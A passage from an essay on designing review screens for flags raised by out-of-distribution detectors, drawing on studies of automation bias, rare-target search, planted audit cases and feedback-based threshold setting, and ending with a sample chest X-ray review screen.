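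Splitting a question doesn't guarantee better answers, however. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which people searched for rare targets. Rarity didn't make people miss more targets when they only had to pick the item that most resembled the target, but it did when they then had to decide whether that item was the target. Reviewers might likewise answer the easy question about unusualness carefully and still accept the model's answer too readily.

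Evidence supports asking reviewers for a first judgement before showing them the model's answer or any explanation. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's formula did no harm when people had already written down their own estimates. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites similar evidence from medical images, where computer marks did more harm when shown with the image than when shown after the clinician's first decision.

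Experience alone doesn't protect people from a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent.

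Recording a reviewer's first judgement also makes it possible to measure reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. When the decision and the advice differ, we can see whether reviewers change their minds at the right times.

The explanation should probably come last, though it may add little. In one study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but then seeing an explanation only made them more confident. On another task, questions from a law-school entrance test, people agreed with correct AI answers and recovered from wrong ones most often when they had written explanations. A reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line, which is rarely possible with a sentence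 about an X-ray.

Making a first judgement takes time, and people may be slow to give up an answer once they have recorded it. The judgement also has to suit the task. Reviewers won't draw their own outline of a liver for each of 59 flags, but they could rate the model's outline before seeing where the five networks disagree.

### Which examples to show

Doctors did not find typical X-rays useful, but typical examples helped people who were new to Kannada digits. So a screen for specialists could start with the nearest training examples, and a screen for novices should include typical ones too.

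Experiments have used between one and fifty examples, but the tasks differed too much for the results to show how many are best. Fifty heartbeats worked because they could be overlaid in one graph. Fifty X-rays would be too many to compare, so three is a reasonable start for images. The screen should also state how many similar patients are in the training data, since three examples can't show that.

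Examples from several classes would make reviewers more sceptical of the model's answer. Estimates from the bird photographs suggest that showing them would break even when 29 percent of flags are correct, or 17 percent if missed errors count double. A classifier whose flags were correct 22 percent of the time, like the liver detector's, would fall between these limits, so its designer would have to decide how bad a missed error is before choosing the display.

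The physicians who were puzzled by strange neighbours saw nothing on the screen to indicate that such beats were rare. A line such as "The training data include 12 patients under two, out of 90,000" would indicate this.

How often the *flag* is correct is a different figure that is harder to present. A frequency helped people in the skin-cancer experiment, but reviewers who read "only 1 flag in 5 is correct" on every case may start to demand more evidence before accepting a flag, as people do when targets are rare. A figure for that kind of case would be safer. For example, "The model was wrong in 31 of 40 earlier reports of an enlarged heart at this age" gives the reviewer a reason to accept this flag without making all flags seem unimportant.

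Some of this can stay hidden until the reviewer asks for it. Text on request gave the best accuracy in Rajhans's test on security alerts. But a hurried reviewer may never open the details, so anything that could change the decision, such as the patient's age, belongs on the first screen. The wording also matters. *The message matters* reports that changes to a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affect how well people detect rare cancers.

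### Sorting flags by cause

For *PIXAL*, Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022) interviewed six analysts who investigate anomalies as part of their jobs, five at a car insurer and one in health care. The analysts wanted to group similar anomalies, because a group suggests a cause and a single odd record usually doesn't. None was comfortable reporting a detector's results without inspecting them first. They also noted that a flag can be correct by the algorithm's criteria and still make no sense to someone who knows the business.

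PIXAL, the tool that the group built, describes each group of anomalies with a simple rule, such as sales in certain states between November and January. To find the rules, the program starts from single conditions and adds others as long as they improve a Bayes factor K:

K = (probability of the data if the group is more anomalous than the rest) / (probability of the data if it is not)

A K below about 3 is hardly any evidence that the group is unusual, while a K above 100 is very strong evidence. K rises with the average anomaly score and with the number of records in the group.

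In the group's demonstration on a shop's sales records, the strongest rules pick out tables, machines and copiers. These have high anomaly scores because they cost more than most office supplies, so the analyst dismisses all of them at once. Another rule picks out a drop in sales during winter storms, which is worth reporting. A high K therefore shows only that a group is unusual, and someone still has to decide whether it matters.

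The evidence for PIXAL is limited. Three analysts, one of whom had also taken part in the interviews, watched a demonstration, directed some of the exploration and gave their opinions. All three found it helpful to see several alternative groupings, but Montambault and colleagues did not measure whether the tool led to better decisions. The *DeepLens* experiment with programmers is stronger evidence that groups reveal causes.

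Deciding a whole group of flagged cases at once could save a hospital hours, but it would repeat any mistake for every patient in the group. "Children under two" would be a poor group because the model's error rate on them depends so much on the diagnosis. Cases in a group should share both the cause of the flag and the model's answer. Reviewers could then use the group's error rate as a starting point but still decide each case separately.

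### When the reviewer can't decide

Many of the physicians who doubted a heartbeat prediction wanted more information before they rejected it. A screen with only two buttons forces reviewers in that position to guess. An "unsure" button could let them send the case to a colleague. Analysts in the second fraud experiment could do this, but the experiment didn't measure the option's effect.

A rough guide to when to use it comes from the skin-disease penalties, which average p for overriding a flag and 0.5 × (1 − p) for accepting it, where p is the probability that the model is wrong. A second opinion that is always right and has a cost of c is better than both when

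c < p < 1 − 2c

With c at 0.1, the reviewer should ask a colleague whenever p is between 10 and 80 percent. With c at 0.25, the range shrinks to between 25 and 50 percent. Colleagues also make mistakes, which narrows the range further.

Breast screening gives a sense of the extra work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites two evaluations in which an AI was one of the two readers of each mammogram. Arbitration, in which another opinion settles a disagreement between the readers, rose by 38 percent in one and 11 percent in the other. But the AI also did half of the readings that radiologists would otherwise have done, which left time for the extra arbitration. A detector saves time in this way only if people stop checking the cases it doesn't flag.

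The colleague should read the case before seeing the first reviewer's answer, because otherwise the second opinion may be little more than agreement with the first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a related argument for combining independent judgements by people and AI instead of giving people the AI's advice.

### Adjusting the threshold from reviewers' answers

Each review produces a label that could improve the detector. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses these labels to set the threshold. In that paper, a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector lets through, the reverse of a false alarm, so "missed input" is a clearer name here.

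Their system flags an input when its score is at or below a threshold γ. A person labels every flagged input as OOD or ordinary, and also labels a random 20 percent of the inputs that the detector let through. Without this random sample, nobody would learn what the detector misses. An OOD input found in the sample counts five times, because it stands for others like it that nobody checked. The system then chooses

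γ = the smallest threshold for which m(γ) + ψ ≤ α

Here m(γ) is the estimated share of OOD inputs that the threshold γ would miss, ψ is a safety margin that shrinks as labels accumulate, and α is the largest acceptable share, set at 5 percent. A smaller γ means fewer flags, so the rule gives reviewers as little work as the safety limit allows.

At first, the margin is so large that no threshold qualifies, and people have to label everything. In simulations, this phase lasted about 1,770 inputs when 20 percent of them were OOD and about 14,170 when 2.5 percent were. Both figures correspond to some 354 OOD inputs, which seems to be what the method needs under these settings. If a hospital applied it to failed liver outlines, which make up 3.25 percent of scans, it would need

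354 / 0.0325 ≈ 10,900 scans

At MD Anderson's rate of 1,890 suitable scans in half a year, staff would have to check every scan for almost three years. Bennett and colleagues also warn that updating the model may require staff to collect failures and set the threshold again.

The method is better suited to busier systems, such as one that screens thousands of payments or uploads a day. In tests on standard photo datasets, it missed at most 5 percent of OOD inputs, while a fixed threshold missed far more. When the kind of OOD input changed halfway through, the method adapted faster if it used only the most recent labels, but using fewer labels also made it less precise.

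No people took part in these tests, and the labels were always right. Real reviewers' mistakes would affect the threshold. If an explanation persuades reviewers to accept false alarms, the system will count ordinary inputs as OOD and keep the threshold stricter than necessary, which produces more false alarms. If they override correct flags, the system will underestimate how many OOD inputs it misses and relax the threshold too far. The labels also cover only the first question, whether an input is unusual. To reduce the model's errors, the system would have to use the answers to the second question, preferably checked against what later happened to the patient.

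### Planting known cases

Ordinary work rarely shows how accurate a reviewer is, because the right answer is often never discovered. Airports address this with Threat Image Projection, described by Becker and colleagues. The system inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. When a screener detects one, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain.

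Evans and colleagues suggest auditing radiologists in a similar way. They gave their 100 planted mammograms invented names and kept them out of the official records, and no radiologist reported recognising one as planted during normal work. But each radiologist saw only about eight of them in nine months, which is too few to assess one person. To measure how often a reviewer overrides flags to within ten percentage points, a hospital would need roughly

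correct flags: 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.1² ≈ 35

false alarms: 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

if the true rates are around 10 and 80 percent. At two planted cases a week, this would take almost a year.

Planted cases may also make reviewers better at the task. Becker and colleagues had students search images for a letter T among similar shapes, or for either a T or an O. The targets were rare, but in some blocks the researchers added 50 images that each contained one. This raised the detection of real targets in all four experiments, for example from 69 to 74 percent in the last one, without increasing false reports. The benefit came mainly from making the targets seem more common.

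The improvement didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When every planted image contained a T, people got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested the reason, which was that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often. A hospital that plants only X-rays of children could therefore make reviewers better at judging those X-rays but not at noticing the effects of a new scanner, and it can't plant a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

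False reports were so rare in these experiments that the results are weak evidence about harder decisions. If every planted flag were correct, reviewers might just learn to accept more flags, so a fair set of planted flags has to include false alarms.

It seems better to give reviewers immediate feedback on planted cases, especially on correct flags that they overrode, and to summarise feedback on the rest from time to time. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each case whether they were right makes the shift caused by rarity larger, probably because most of the messages confirm that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who reads "false alarm" after four flags in five could likewise learn to expect nothing.

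### One possible screen

Suppose a detector flags the chest X-ray of a 14-month-old, and the model has reported an enlarged heart. The numbers on the screen are made up for this example.

The screen first shows the X-ray and one line: "The AI may be unreliable for this image. Please read it first." The radiologist records a first reading of the heart by selecting "normal", "enlarged" or "unsure". The model's answer then appears with the reason for the flag: "AI: enlarged heart. The patient is 14 months old. The training data include 12 patients under two, out of 90,000." The model's record appears below it: "Wrong in 31 of 40 earlier reports of an enlarged heart at this age." If the error rate is this high, the hospital may prefer to leave out the model's answer.

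The detector can't provide the reason for a flag, because it registers only that the image is unusual. The system has to take the patient's age from the medical record and compare it with the ages in the training data. When nothing in the record stands out, the reason should read "cause unknown", since a guess would sound as convincing as a fact.

A "details" button shows the three nearest training images, each with the patient's age and confirmed diagnosis, and one typical image with a different label. It also shows a heatmap, but only if most of the unusualness comes from one small area. A link leads to other recent flags with the same cause and the same answer from the model. The radiologist then answers the two questions, whether the image is unlike the training data and whether the model is wrong. If the radiologist answers "unsure" to the second question, the X-ray goes to a colleague,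 who starts with a blank screen.

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the element's effect on people, though usually on another task. "Inferred" means related results support the element, and "untested" means only reasoning supports it.

| Element | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the model's answer | Tested | The notice alone worked best on wildlife photographs |
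| First reading before the answer | Tested | It removed the harm from a formula for apartment prices |
| Reason that names the cause | Tested | It helped with apartment prices, but never came with a false alarm |
| Number of similar training cases | Untested | Physicians understood the imbalance once someone explained it |
| Error rate as a frequency | Tested | It improved reliance in skin-cancer screening |
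| Nearest examples | Tested | Results were mixed and depended on what people knew |
| Typical example | Tested | It helped novices with digits, but doctors found it useless |
| Details on request | Tested | It did best on security alerts, with no group that lacked an explanation |
| Heatmap only for local causes | Inferred | Heatmaps helped with circuit boards, where defects are local |
| Link to similar flags | Inferred | Groups and highlights helped programmers find causes |
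| Two separate questions | Inferred | A model can be right about an unusual input |
| "Unsure" button | Untested | Fraud analysts had one, but nobody measured its effect |
| Planted cases | Tested | They helped students find rare letters |

The screen takes longer to use than a pair of buttons. At MD Anderson's rate, the liver detector would raise about 280 flags in half a year. If each took three minutes instead of one, the reviews would take 14 hours instead of 5, which a hospital could easily manage. A bank with 280 flags an hour could not spend three minutes on each. It would do better to show only the reason and the error rate, and to keep the full screen for payments large enough to justify the time.
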